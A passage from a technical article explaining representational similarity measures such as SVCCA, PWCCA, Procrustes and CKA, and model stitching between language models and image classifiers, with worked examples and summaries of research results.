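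SVCCA first removes low-variance directions because CCA counts every direction equally, however little variance it has. Suppose layer Y gains a second column equal to 0.01 times Z. Y's two correlations with X are then 1 and 0, so the CCA score falls from 1 to 0.5, although the new column holds only 0.01% of Y's variance. SVCCA drops that column, which returns the score to 1.

Raghu and colleagues also found evidence that a network can stay accurate without most of its directions. They used SVCCA to compare two image classifiers trained from different random starts. When they restricted a layer of 512 neurons to the 25 leading directions that SVCCA found, accuracy stayed nearly the same. But these networks distinguished only ten classes, so a language model may need many more directions.

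The choice of variance threshold can move the SVCCA score from near 0 to 1, or from near 1 to 0. In the earlier example, two layers share one direction with variance 100 and have 99 unrelated directions, each with variance 1. CCA gives 0.01. A 99% threshold keeps 99 of the 100 directions in each layer, so the score hardly changes. A 50% threshold keeps only the large direction, so the score is 1. If the layers instead share the 99 small directions and differ in the large one, CCA gives 0.99 and SVCCA at 50% gives 0. In a language model layer where a single coordinate holds more than 99% of the variance, even the usual 99% threshold can leave only one direction to compare.

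"99% of the variance" is ambiguous. The appendix to *SVCCA* adds up singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while other descriptions of the method add up variances. In the example with one large shared direction, a 50% threshold keeps one direction if variances are summed, giving a score of 1.00, but 46 directions if singular values are summed, giving a score of 0.02.

Truncation also makes SVCCA less invariant than CCA. Stretching a direction can raise its variance enough to pass the threshold, so Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the retained subspace stays the same. Raghu and colleagues found a small effect of this kind with batch normalisation, which rescales each coordinate separately. This rescaling doesn't affect CCA, but the SVCCA similarity between the representations before and after it was slightly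 below 1 because it had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

On the toy pair, SVCCA still gives 1. Each of X's two directions holds half the variance, so both survive truncation, and the mean correlation is still taken over Y's single direction. An example in the appendix to *SVCCA* shows the same problem. Layer A has 50 directions, layer B has those 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and layer C has those 50 plus 150 other useful ones. CCA gives the same score for A and B as for A and C. Truncation cuts B to 50 directions and leaves C with 200, but the mean correlation with A is 1 in both cases. Only the number of directions kept distinguishes the two cases, so researchers should report it with the score.

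### PWCCA

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions and weighted them instead. They had compared layers partway through training with the same layers at the end, in image classifiers and in LSTM language models, which are recurrent networks. Many correlations were still changing after the networks' performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest stayed stable, while the 100 least settled kept drifting, and the researchers concluded that these were probably noise.

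Their score, projection-weighted CCA, is

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

where hᵢ is the i-th matched direction in layer X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. A direction has a large weight if it accounts for much of the layer's activations.

PWCCA takes its weights from only one of the two layers, and the choice of layer can change the score a great deal. When Y has the faint second column, its weights are 2 for the language direction and 0.02 for the faint one, so PWCCA is 2/2.02, or 0.99. With weights from X, whose two columns vary equally, PWCCA is 0.5. Kornblith and colleagues combined the scores from both choices of layer to make the comparison symmetric.

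Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial data with 200 neurons and 2,000 data points. They varied the number of dimensions that carried a signal shared by both layers from 20 to 199, and the rest carried independent noise. As the shared part shrank, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA stayed nearly constant. They made the noise weaker than the signal, so the test shows that the weighting works if the unshared directions are weak. The unimportant directions of a trained transformer may not be weak.

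On real networks, the weighting changed some results. Morcos and colleagues trained image classifiers either on correct labels or on shuffled ones, which a network can only memorise. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did. CCA with a plain mean showed the same broad pattern but missed a rise in similarity among the correctly trained networks in the last two layers. In a deeper LSTM, PWCCA showed the lower layers settling before the upper ones, while CCA with a plain mean gave noticeably different results.

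Rotating the layer that supplies the weights can also change the PWCCA score, which is a drawback for transformers because rotating the residual stream need not affect a model's predictions. Suppose that layer has three uncorrelated columns with equal variance, which correlate at 1, 0.2 and 0.1 with their matches. PWCCA is 0.43, but rotating the last two columns into each other by 45 degrees lowers it to 0.37. The absolute values in the weights cause this. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns the score into the R² of a linear regression, the share of one layer's variance that a linear map from the other can predict. Rotation does not change R². In the toy pair, R² is 1 for predicting Y from X and 0.5 for predicting X from Y, so the two values together show the lost coordinate that CCA misses.

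### Orthogonal Procrustes

CCA allows any linear map between the layers. In the orthogonal Procrustes problem, the researcher allows only a rotation or reflection Q, and measures how much of Y the rotated X fails to match:

‖Y − XQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(YᵀXQ)

Rotation does not change the first two terms, so the best Q is the one that makes the trace largest. If the SVD of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, that rotation is Q = UVᵀ, and the trace equals the sum of the singular values. Hence

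(Procrustes distance)² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖\*

The two matrices must have the same width. Klabunde and colleagues describe two ways to match widths that differ: adding columns of zeros to the narrower matrix, or reducing the wider one to its largest principal components.

With a column of zeros added to Y, the squared distance for the toy pair is 8 + 4 − 2 × 4 = 4. This equals the sum of squares of X's second column, the sentence type, which no rotation can turn into zeros. If both layers are first scaled to a total size of 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 4/(√8 × 2), or 0.59. The fraction 4/(√8 × 2), or 0.71, is a similarity score, and it equals linear CKA here because all the toy directions vary equally.

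After this scaling, the Procrustes distance ignores the same changes as linear CKA. In how it weights directions, it lies between CKA and CCA. Take a direction in X with variance λ that correlates perfectly with a direction in Y with variance μ. It contributes 1 to the total in CCA, √(λμ) in Procrustes and λμ in CKA. The two examples with 100 directions show the effect:

| Score | Layers share only the large direction | Layers share only the 99 small directions |
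|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA correlation | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Procrustes gives 0.50 in both cases because about half of each layer's variance is shared. Kornblith and colleagues describe another intermediate method, canonical ridge, which adds a constant to the variances in CCA. A constant of zero gives CCA, and a very large one gives CKA after suitable normalisation. They considered canonical ridge less useful for exploration because it requires choosing the constant.

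The scores therefore suit different questions:

| Score | Changes it ignores | Toy pair | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Any invertible linear map | 1.00 | Can a linear map recover the narrower layer from the wider one? |
| SVCCA | Rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps if the kept subspace stays the same | 1.00 | Can a linear map do so for the high-variance directions? |
| PWCCA | Uniform scaling; any invertible map of the layer that does not supply the weights | 1.00 | How well do the directions that account for most of one layer correlate with the other? |
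| Procrustes, scaled | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.71 | How closely do the layers fit after the best rotation? |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.71 | Do the layers arrange the inputs alike, chiefly along their largest directions? |

### From early transformers to current language models

Voita, Sennrich and Titov applied PWCCA to transformers in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019). They studied models trained to translate sentences, predict the next word, or fill in masked words. They asked how much processing happens in each layer, which tokens influence others most, and which tokens gain the most information from others, and they treated each question as a comparison between representations. They ran whole sentences through the models, so that each vector reflected its context, and recorded the vectors of the tokens they wanted to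 study. They then stacked the vectors from each of two layers, or two models, into a matrix and calculated PWCCA between the two matrices.

They interpret a score of 1 to mean that the two sets of vectors are linear transformations of each other, so a layer that only rotated or stretched its input would count as doing no processing. This suits a study of information flow because an invertible linear map neither adds nor removes information.

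CCA is less suitable when scale matters, and Kornblith and colleagues found a case in transformers where it does. They trained ten English-to-German translation models from different random initialisations and compared their encoders on 75,804 tokens, enough to avoid the perfect scores that CCA gives on small samples. For activations recorded after the learned rescaling that follows normalisation, CKA showed a checkerboard pattern, in which inputs to attention sublayers resembled inputs to other attention sublayers more than inputs to feed-forward sublayers. CCA could not show this pattern because rescaling each coordinate separately leaves every canonical correlation unchanged.

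Recent studies of language models often use SVCCA to check CKA results. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the models' representations were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. Mean CKA was 0.897 on these hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones, and the corresponding SVCCA scores were 0.847 and 0.793. SVCCA gives equal weight to every direction it keeps, so finding the same pattern with it makes it less likely that a few dominant directions produced the difference in CKA.

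SVCCA confirmed the CKA result here but added no new finding, and the confirmation is weaker than it looks. The hard group had 201 problems and the easy group 224, far fewer than the models' widths, so plain CCA would have given a score of 1 for both groups. SVCCA's truncation reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If it left 100 directions in each layer, two unrelated random layers would have a mean squared correlation of 0.50 on the hard problems and 0.45 on the easy ones, a gap caused only by the difference in group size.

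A stronger reason to use SVCCA is to test whether a linear map could connect two models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) did this with embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. The researchers kept a fixed number of components, 64 or 128, and found consistently high correlations across datasets and pairs of models. They took this as evidence of a shared subspace that linear alignment could use. Chance is unlikely to explain the correlations, because even on the 2,000 test examples alone, 64 random components would give a mean squared correlation of only about 0.03.

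CKA has done better than CCA and SVCCA at telling related models from unrelated ones. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares features of two language models' attention patterns to check whether one model derives from the other. Unrelated models scored 0.31 on average with CCA, 0.24 with SVCCA and 0.16 with CKA, while related models still scored 0.99 with CKA. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that SVCCA also distinguished models less clearly in tests of unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data. The paper compares models after unlearning with a model retrained without the data. SVCCA made them look more alike than CKA did, and so made the unlearning look more successful.

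Scores called SVCCA are not always comparable between papers. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the mean correlation with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations. The transformation stretches values near 1, so 0.5 becomes 0.55 while 0.99 becomes 2.65. A few nearly perfect matches can therefore outweigh many moderate ones, and the total has no upper limit. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) keeps the mean but applies SVCCA to the weights of sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into simpler features. Its scores measure how similar two sets of learned features are, rather than how similarly two layers respond to the same texts.

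## Joining two models with a stitching layer

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one model, the sender, to the upper layers of another, the receiver, to test whether the receiver can use the sender's activations. RSA, CKA and CCA only compare recorded activations, so they can't test this.

### The stitched model and its penalty

The construction is the same for any pair of models:

- Freeze both models, so that none of their weights can change.
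- Run an input through the sender up to layer l and take the vector at each token.
- Pass each vector through a small map, the stitching layer s.
- Put the results where the receiver's own activations after layer m would be, and run the rest of the receiver.
- Measure the loss of the stitched model and subtract the loss of the intact receiver on the same inputs.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, use a notation that amounts to

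stitched model = g(>m) ∘ s ∘ f(≤l)

where f(≤l) is the sender up to layer l, g(>m) is everything in the receiver after layer m, and the functions apply from right to left.

The difference in the last step is the stitching penalty. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), define it using the best stitching layer in some chosen family S:

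penalty = min over s in S of loss(g(>m) ∘ s ∘ f(≤l)) − loss(g)

If the penalty is zero, the sender's lower layers work as well for the receiver as the receiver's own, and if it is negative, they work better. The penalty is measured in the same units as the model's performance, such as loss or accuracy, so a penalty of 3 percentage points of accuracy has a plain meaning, unlike the difference between CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

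Training may not find the best stitching layer, so the measured penalty can be too high. Two baselines help researchers interpret the penalty. The first stitches a model to itself. The identity map would give a penalty of zero, so anything above zero reflects imperfect training. The second uses an untrained network as the sender, which shows how much the stitching layer and the receiver achieve without a useful representation.

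### Why the stitching layer is simple

The stitching layer is usually an affine map, s(h) = hW + b, where W is a matrix and b is a bias vector. If the sender is GPT-2 small, with width 768, and the receiver is GPT-2 medium, with width 1,024, then W has 768 × 1,024 = 786,432 entries and b has 1,024, for a total of 787,456 parameters. A single layer of GPT-2 medium has about 12.6 million parameters, sixteen times as many.

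A map is necessary because the columns of the two layers do not correspond. An affine map can undo a reordering or any rotation of the residual stream, and its bias can shift the sender's average activation to the receiver's.

A much more powerful map would make the comparison uninformative, since it could turn any representation into any other. As an extreme case, Bansal and colleagues retrained all the upper layers and found that this can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. They therefore choose stitching layers that keep the stitched model within the receiver's architecture. For transformers, this means applying the same linear map to each token's representation. A map that could combine tokens might do what attention normally does, such as adding information from an earlier word that the sender's representation did not yet include.

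The family of maps also determines which changes to the sender's activations leave the penalty unchanged. If the researcher allows only rotations, rotating the activations doesn't change the penalty, but stretching them may. If the researcher allows any affine map, applying any invertible linear map to the activations leaves the penalty unchanged, so stitching is as permissive as CCA. But unlike CCA, which counts all directions equally, stitching gives more weight to directions that affect the receiver's output more.

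### Three ways to obtain the map

In task-loss matching, the researcher runs the stitched model on the task and adjusts W and b by gradient descent until the loss stops falling. The gradients have to pass through the receiver's upper layers, which stay frozen. This method directly optimizes the quantity used to calculate the penalty.

In direct matching, the researcher records both models' activations on the same tokens and fits W and b to reproduce the receiver's activations from the sender's. With both activation matrices centred, least squares has the solution

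W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

where X is the sender's matrix and Y the receiver's. The bias then follows from the two means. Researchers often add a small constant to the diagonal of XᵀX (ridge regression) to keep the inverse stable. Direct matching is cheaper because the receiver's upper layers play no part in the fitting, but it needs rows that correspond. That is difficult if the models split text into different tokens. The error also has to come from tokens outside the fitting sample, since a wide sender can fit a small sample perfectly, as with CCA.

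Direct matching and task-loss matching can produce different stitching layers. Suppose the sender contains the toy layer Y and the receiver contains the toy layer X. The receiver's upper layers output only the language of a sentence, based on the sign of the first coordinate. Direct matching maps y to (y, 0), and the receiver's output is correct. Task-loss matching might instead map y to (5y, 3), which gives equally correct output even though layer X never produces such vectors. Stitching can give a false positive in this way, because the receiver performs well on activations unlike its own.

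Direct matching, by contrast, fits the receiver's activations by squared error, which weights directions by their variance. The map can therefore reproduce most of the variance and still miss a low-variance direction that the output depends on. *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a linear map between small language models reached an R² of 0.883, but the receiver did worse on multi-step reasoning tasks when it used the mapped activations.

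The third option, identity stitching, passes the sender's vectors to the receiver unchanged. It makes sense only if the two models already share a coordinate system, which models trained from separate random starts generally don't. If the sender's representation is X rotated by 45 degrees, its first coordinate is 0 for inputs 2 and 3, so a receiver that uses that coordinate to identify language cannot classify half of the sentences. Linear CKA between the two layers would still be 1. Fine-tuning seems not to reorder or rotate neurons, so models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should still share a coordinate system. Brown and colleagues give this reason for using identity stitching on fine-tuned copies of BERT.

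### Stitching has a direction

In the toy pair, layer X maps to layer Y exactly, giving an R² of 1. The best map from Y to X sends y to (y, 0) and recovers only half of X's variance, giving an R² of 0.5.

The resulting penalty depends on the receiver. If the upper layers on top of X predict whether a sentence is a question, their output is no better than a guess when the sender has layer Y, because the second coordinate is always 0. If they predict the language, the penalty is zero. Linear CKA is 0.71 in all these cases because its formula is symmetric in the two layers and does not include the receiver's task.

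Bansal and colleagues see it as an advantage that a stitching layer can ignore information the task doesn't need. In their example, adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original, but a stitching layer can discard the noise. The drawback is that the result depends on the task, so two layers that are interchangeable for one task may not be for another.

### What stitching first showed about image classifiers

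Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2015). They used a linear layer to join the lower part of one convolutional network to the upper part of another, and scored the resulting "Franken-CNN" on the original task. They took a successful stitch as a sign that the two representations are equivalent. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise scenes were compatible with AlexNet, an object classifier.

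Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether all successful networks arrive at roughly the same internal representations, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario. In the opposite "snowflakes" scenario, each network has its own representations, which are incompatible with those of other networks. The researchers mostly used ResNets, convolutional classifiers with residual connections, and trained the stitching layers on the task loss.

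| Difference between the two networks | Stitching | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Up to 3% error | Varied, and could be 0 |
| Training with labels or by self-supervision | Up to 5% error | 0.35 to 0.9 |
| More data, longer training or greater width in the sender | Improved the receiver | Low, with values down to 0 for data and 0.7 for width |

Self-supervision here means training on targets derived from the images instead of human labels. In the most distinctive result, shown in the last row, a sender trained on more data improved a weaker receiver, whereas CKA could show only that the two networks differed. Untrained senders produced high penalties, particularly at deep layers, so the stitching layer had not simply learned the task. Bansal and colleagues concluded that good networks learn similar representations and that better networks learn better versions of them.

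The results more firmly support the narrower conclusion that, when the penalty is low, an affine map can extract what the receiver needs from the sender's layer. A low penalty does not show what else the sender represents or whether the receiver's own activations looked the same.

In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik and colleagues also studied image models. They joined pairs of trained networks with one affine layer and judged the match by both the stitched network's performance and the similarity of the activations. Existing similarity scores did not necessarily reflect performance. In their view, a successful stitch established functional similarity, which researchers should measure separately from representational similarity.

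### GeLU and SoLU language models

Brown and colleagues applied stitching to small language models that differed only in the activation function of their feed-forward layers. Most transformers of the time used GeLU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. SoLU, which is x · softmax(x), makes each neuron's output depend on the others, amplifying large outputs and shrinking small ones. Its designers intended it to make single neurons easier to interpret. In earlier tests, SoLU models performed about as well as GeLU models, but those tests ran or fine-tuned the whole model and so revealed little about its intermediate layers.

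The researchers stitched a model with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and one with four layers (13 million). They connected the residual streams after each layer they tested, using an affine map with an additional LayerNorm. They trained each map for 2,000 steps on the next-token loss with the validation set of the Pile, a large collection of English text.

At every layer and in both sizes, the loss was higher with a SoLU sender and a GeLU receiver than the other way round. Brown and colleagues suggest that GeLU layers may contain strictly more information useful for predicting text, and conjecture that SoLU reduces a layer's capacity. GeLU would then resemble X in the toy pair, and SoLU would resemble Y.

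The researchers also stitched each model to itself. SoLU to SoLU gave a lower loss than GeLU to GeLU, so SoLU models were easier to stitch. Both mixed combinations did worse than GeLU to GeLU, so they argue that training difficulties cannot explain the whole penalty.

Stitching GeLU into SoLU worked better than the reverse, but in the baselines SoLU was also the easier model to stitch into. Some of the gap between the two directions may come from that ease and not from any extra information in GeLU layers. The LayerNorm also discards the length of each vector, which may prevent the stitching layer from reproducing the identity exactly, even between a model and itself. The experiment is good evidence that the two kinds of model are not interchangeable at their intermediate layers, but weaker evidence that one represents more information than the other.

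### Carrying features between models of different sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used stitching to save work in training interpretability tools. Researchers train these tools on one model's activations, and an affine map between that model and another might let them reuse the tools on the second model.

The researchers worked with pairs from the same family: GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia 70M and 160M, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They chose a layer in the smaller model, usually near the middle, and paired it with the layer of the larger one that had the highest SVCCA score. For each pair they trained a map up to the larger model and a map down to the smaller one at the same time, by direct matching. The training objective had four terms:

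- the error of the upward map in reproducing the larger model's activations
- the error of the downward map in reproducing the smaller model's activations
- the error after going up and back down
- the error after going down and back up

The last two terms push the maps to invert each other. The activations came from 180,000 samples of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the researchers measured next-token loss on another 1,000.

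| Sender → receiver | Receiver alone | Stitched model | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small → medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A penalty of 0.31 therefore means this probability is typically about 27% lower, and a penalty of 0.92 means it is about 60% lower.

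Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, and say that the weaker model limits the performance of each pair. GPT-2 small into medium fits this well, with a stitched loss of 3.08 compared with 3.07 for the small model alone. The other pairs fit less well, and all six stitched models have a higher loss than either of the models they combine. The lower layers of Gemma 2 2B provide enough information for its own upper layers to reach a loss of 2.52, but the upper layers of the 9B model reach only 3.28 when given the mapped output of those lower layers. Missing information in the smaller model cannot account for that gap. Some of it may come from direct matching, which does not train the map on the loss.

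The round trips raised the loss much less. Going from GPT-2 medium to the small model's space and back increased it by only 1.4%, even though that space has 768 dimensions and medium's has 1,024. Medium can therefore perform nearly as well without the lost directions. But because the training objective directly rewards accurate round trips, the result doesn't show that the remaining directions mean the same thing in both models.

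The main application was to sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features. To use a small model's autoencoder on a larger model, one can map the larger model's activation down, run the autoencoder, and map the result back up. Since both maps are affine, they can be folded into the autoencoder's own weights:

| Part of the autoencoder | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
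| Encoder matrix | E | P↓E |
| Encoder bias | e | b↓E + e |
| Decoder matrix | D | DP↑ |
| Decoder bias | d | dP↑ + b↑ |

Here P↓ and b↓ are the matrix and bias of the downward map, and P↑ and b↑ those of the upward map. The transferred autoencoder runs on the larger model with no additional steps. Without further training, however, it was much worse than the original, and the share of unexplained variance rose from 0.11 to 0.39 for GPT-2, from 0.17 to 0.52 for Pythia and from 0.21 to 0.42 for Gemma. One reason is that its features can occupy only as many dimensions as the small model has.

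The transferred autoencoder was more useful as a starting point for training. Chen and colleagues continued to train it on Pythia 160M and compared it with one that started from random weights. The transferred autoencoder needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance, including the computation for the stitching layer. The stitching layer took only 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full training run of the autoencoder.

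The transfer saves compute only if the small model's autoencoder already exists or would be trained anyway, because training it took 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than the transfer could save. The estimates also leave out the compute needed to run the language models and collect activations. For small autoencoders, the stitching layer used more compute than it saved.

Single directions transferred between models with mixed results. Averaged over eight datasets, a linear classifier trained on Pythia 70M's activations worked about as well on mapped activations from Pythia 160M as a classifier trained on the 160M model's own activations. Results for steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change the language of its answers, varied by language. In Gemma 2 9B, a German vector from the 2B model produced German in 83% of answers, compared with 85% for the 9B model's own vector.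 For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. For French, the transferred vector did much better than the model's own, with 69% against 9%.

Languages that were more common in OpenWebText tended to transfer better. Steering for general instructions, such as the format of an answer, transferred poorly. Chen and colleagues suspect that the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation cause this, since they were absent from the text used to fit the maps. In both cases, the fitting text probably limits transfer, so a good fit on web pages does not guarantee a good fit on other kinds of text.

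They also asked which features transfer. They used a second language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. Features active in every version, such as one that responds to the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest counted as semantic. In GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. This fits the idea that a larger model uses much of its extra width for more specific meanings, although the rewriting separates the two kinds of features imperfectly.

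### Hybrids of base and post-trained checkpoints

Stitching can also show where two models differ. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied why some language models became worse after post-training (the stage that turns a pretrained base model into an assistant) at judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. He compared base models with checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues.

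Laubrock used identity stitching because both checkpoints came from the same pretrained weights. He checked in several ways whether their representations were compatible. The hybrids still predicted text fluently, and linear CKA between the two checkpoints was 0.97 or higher at the tokens of the judged text. He notes that the CKA values are weak evidence because standard CKA is biased upward with only 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions.

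The measure of performance was d′, which is 0 for guessing, positive if a model tends to rate AI texts as more AI-like, and negative if it tends to do the reverse. On summaries of textbook chapters, Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers, gave these results:

| First 8 layers | Remaining 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
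| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The first eight layers determined whether the model could make the judgment, even though the answer emerges in the upper layers. If fine-tuning had changed only the last steps from representation to answer, the upper layers would have decided the outcome. Similarly, in a second model, OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full decline.

However, a hybrid can perform better or worse than the model that supplied its lower layers. The Apertus hybrid with fine-tuned lower layers did worse than the fully fine-tuned model. Replacing only the base model's first layer with the fine-tuned version raised d′ to 0.73, above both original models. Of the 18 Apertus hybrids, 6 scored reliably outside the range between the two original models.

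To see whether stitching itself caused this, Laubrock repeated the procedure on a task that fine-tuning had barely affected, judging whether factual statements were true. The Apertus hybrids stayed within 0.02 of their parents' range on this task. But the models were good at it, while their judgments of the summaries were close to chance. Near chance, a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. Laubrock says a better control would have been a task on which the models were near chance both before and after fine-tuning. The result held in only one direction on short chat messages, where eight base layers removed the effect of fine-tuning from Apertus but eight fine-tuned layers did not produce it.

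He concludes that the early layers' weights are enough to carry the difference into another network, but that this doesn't prove the difference arises there. An identity stitch replaces the residual stream at every token. When he exchanged the stream only at selected tokens after layer 16, exchanging it at the summary tokens had no effect, while exchanging it at the tokens of the question and answer prompt transferred the full difference. By that depth, the change lay in how the model used the text to answer the question.

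### Frozen models from different families

Kotama and colleagues tried to join a version of Pythia 6.9B, a transformer, with RWKV-4-Raven-7B, a recurrent network that summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size state instead of using attention. The models were a favourable pair for stitching because both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096 and split text into the same tokens.

Their connecting map, which they call an adapter, is much larger than a normal stitching layer. It has 268.5 million parameters, sixteen times as many as an affine map between two layers of this width. Each model has an encoder into a shared space and a decoder out of it, and all 32 layers use the same four networks. The adapter is trained to reconstruct each model's activations from the shared space and to give both models the same position in that space for the same token. It is not trained to predict one model's activations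 from the other's, and its training does not use the task loss.

On new text, the adapter explained 56% of the variance in Pythia's activations when predicting them from RWKV's, and 59% in the other direction. It reached only about 70% even when it reconstructed a model's activations from that same model. An affine map fitted by ridge regression did nearly as well across models, with 49% and 54% on a selection of layers. By contrast, CKA between layers at the same depth averaged only 0.05, but it used the raw activations, in which a few large coordinates can determine the score.

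The stitched models answered science questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Pythia alone scored 65.3% and RWKV alone 61.8%. The table also includes same-model baselines, in which a model's activations pass through the adapter and back into the same model.

| Layers before the switch | RWKV → Pythia | Pythia → Pythia | Pythia → RWKV | RWKV → RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
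| 5 | 59.6% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| 9 | 59.0% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 59.8% |
| 17 | 48.6% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 54.8% |
| 25 | 47.0% | 59.4% | 59.6% | 52.2% |

Every cross-family model scored well above chance, but none matched Pythia. With Pythia as the receiver, the baselines show that some of the loss comes from the adapter alone and the rest from changing models. How well the adapter fits the activations doesn't predict accuracy. For RWKV into Pythia, the adapter explained between 55% and 58% of the variance at all four depths, while accuracy fell from 59.6% to 47.0%.

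The most practical combination runs 5 layers of Pythia and then 27 of RWKV. A transformer stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, so keeping 5 of 32 attention layers cuts that memory by 84.4%. Sending the output of Pythia's first 5 layers straight to its final output step saves the same memory but scores only 26.8%, so the RWKV layers clearly improve the score. But RWKV on its own needs none of this memory, and its accuracy was not significantly different from the combination's.

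How well the connection worked also depended heavily on the kind of text. Kotama and colleagues trained the adapter only on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses. For the same combination, their figures imply a penalty relative to RWKV of 0.12 on Alpaca and 1.38 on Wikipedia articles. An affine map fitted separately to each kind of text had the same penalty on Alpaca but only 0.65 on Wikipedia, so some of the failure came from the adapter's narrow training rather than a mismatch between the two models. The larger adapter did help in the other direction, from RWKV into Pythia, where replacing it with an affine map lowered accuracy by 8 to 23 percentage points on ARC-Easy and a second science test.

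## When stitching succeeds between unlike representations

A stitched model can perform well even when the sender represents its inputs very differently from the receiver. The evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of it involves stitching layers trained on the task loss.

### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had 10 to 18 layers, and all exceeded 90% accuracy. For all 256 ordered pairs of networks, Hernandez and colleagues connected every residual block of the sender to every residual block of the receiver. A residual block is a group of layers whose output the network adds to its input. Bansal and colleagues had joined networks only at corresponding layers.

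Stitching accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer was at the same relative depth as the receiver's or deeper. The bright cells in the heatmap therefore filled a triangle, not the expected diagonal in which each sender layer matches one receiver layer and perhaps its neighbours. A receiver could take activations from near the end of another network, run them through almost all of its own layers, and still classify the photographs correctly. The same triangle appeared between a ResNet with 18 layers and one with 34. Untrained networks gave low accuracy almost everywhere, which suggests that the stitching layers could not solve the task alone.

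Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for this success. The first is that late layers may keep more detail about the image than researchers usually assume, or may keep little more than the class, so that the stitching layer needs to pass on only the class. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from the receiver's own but still lead to the right answer.

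To test the hypothesis, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the ones the receiver normally produces, and compared the results with those from stitching layers trained to match the receiver's activations directly. Layers trained on the task loss usually produced activations further from the receiver's than the directly matched layers did, as the hypothesis predicts, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than they had hoped, so they drew no conclusion. The directly matched layers gave poor accuracy.

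### Two checks that task-loss matching fails

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, asked whether stitching meets two basic requirements. The first is that every layer in a network should be most similar to itself. The second is that when two networks differ only in their random initialization, every layer should be most similar to its counterpart in the other network. Kornblith and colleagues had used this second requirement as their layer identification test.

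They trained ten ResNet-18 networks, with 8 blocks each, and ten small vision transformers called ViT-Ti, with 12 blocks each. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them as tokens. The table gives the share of layers for which each method picked the right match:

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, ViT | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
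| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.50% | 8.33% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by error of fit | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |

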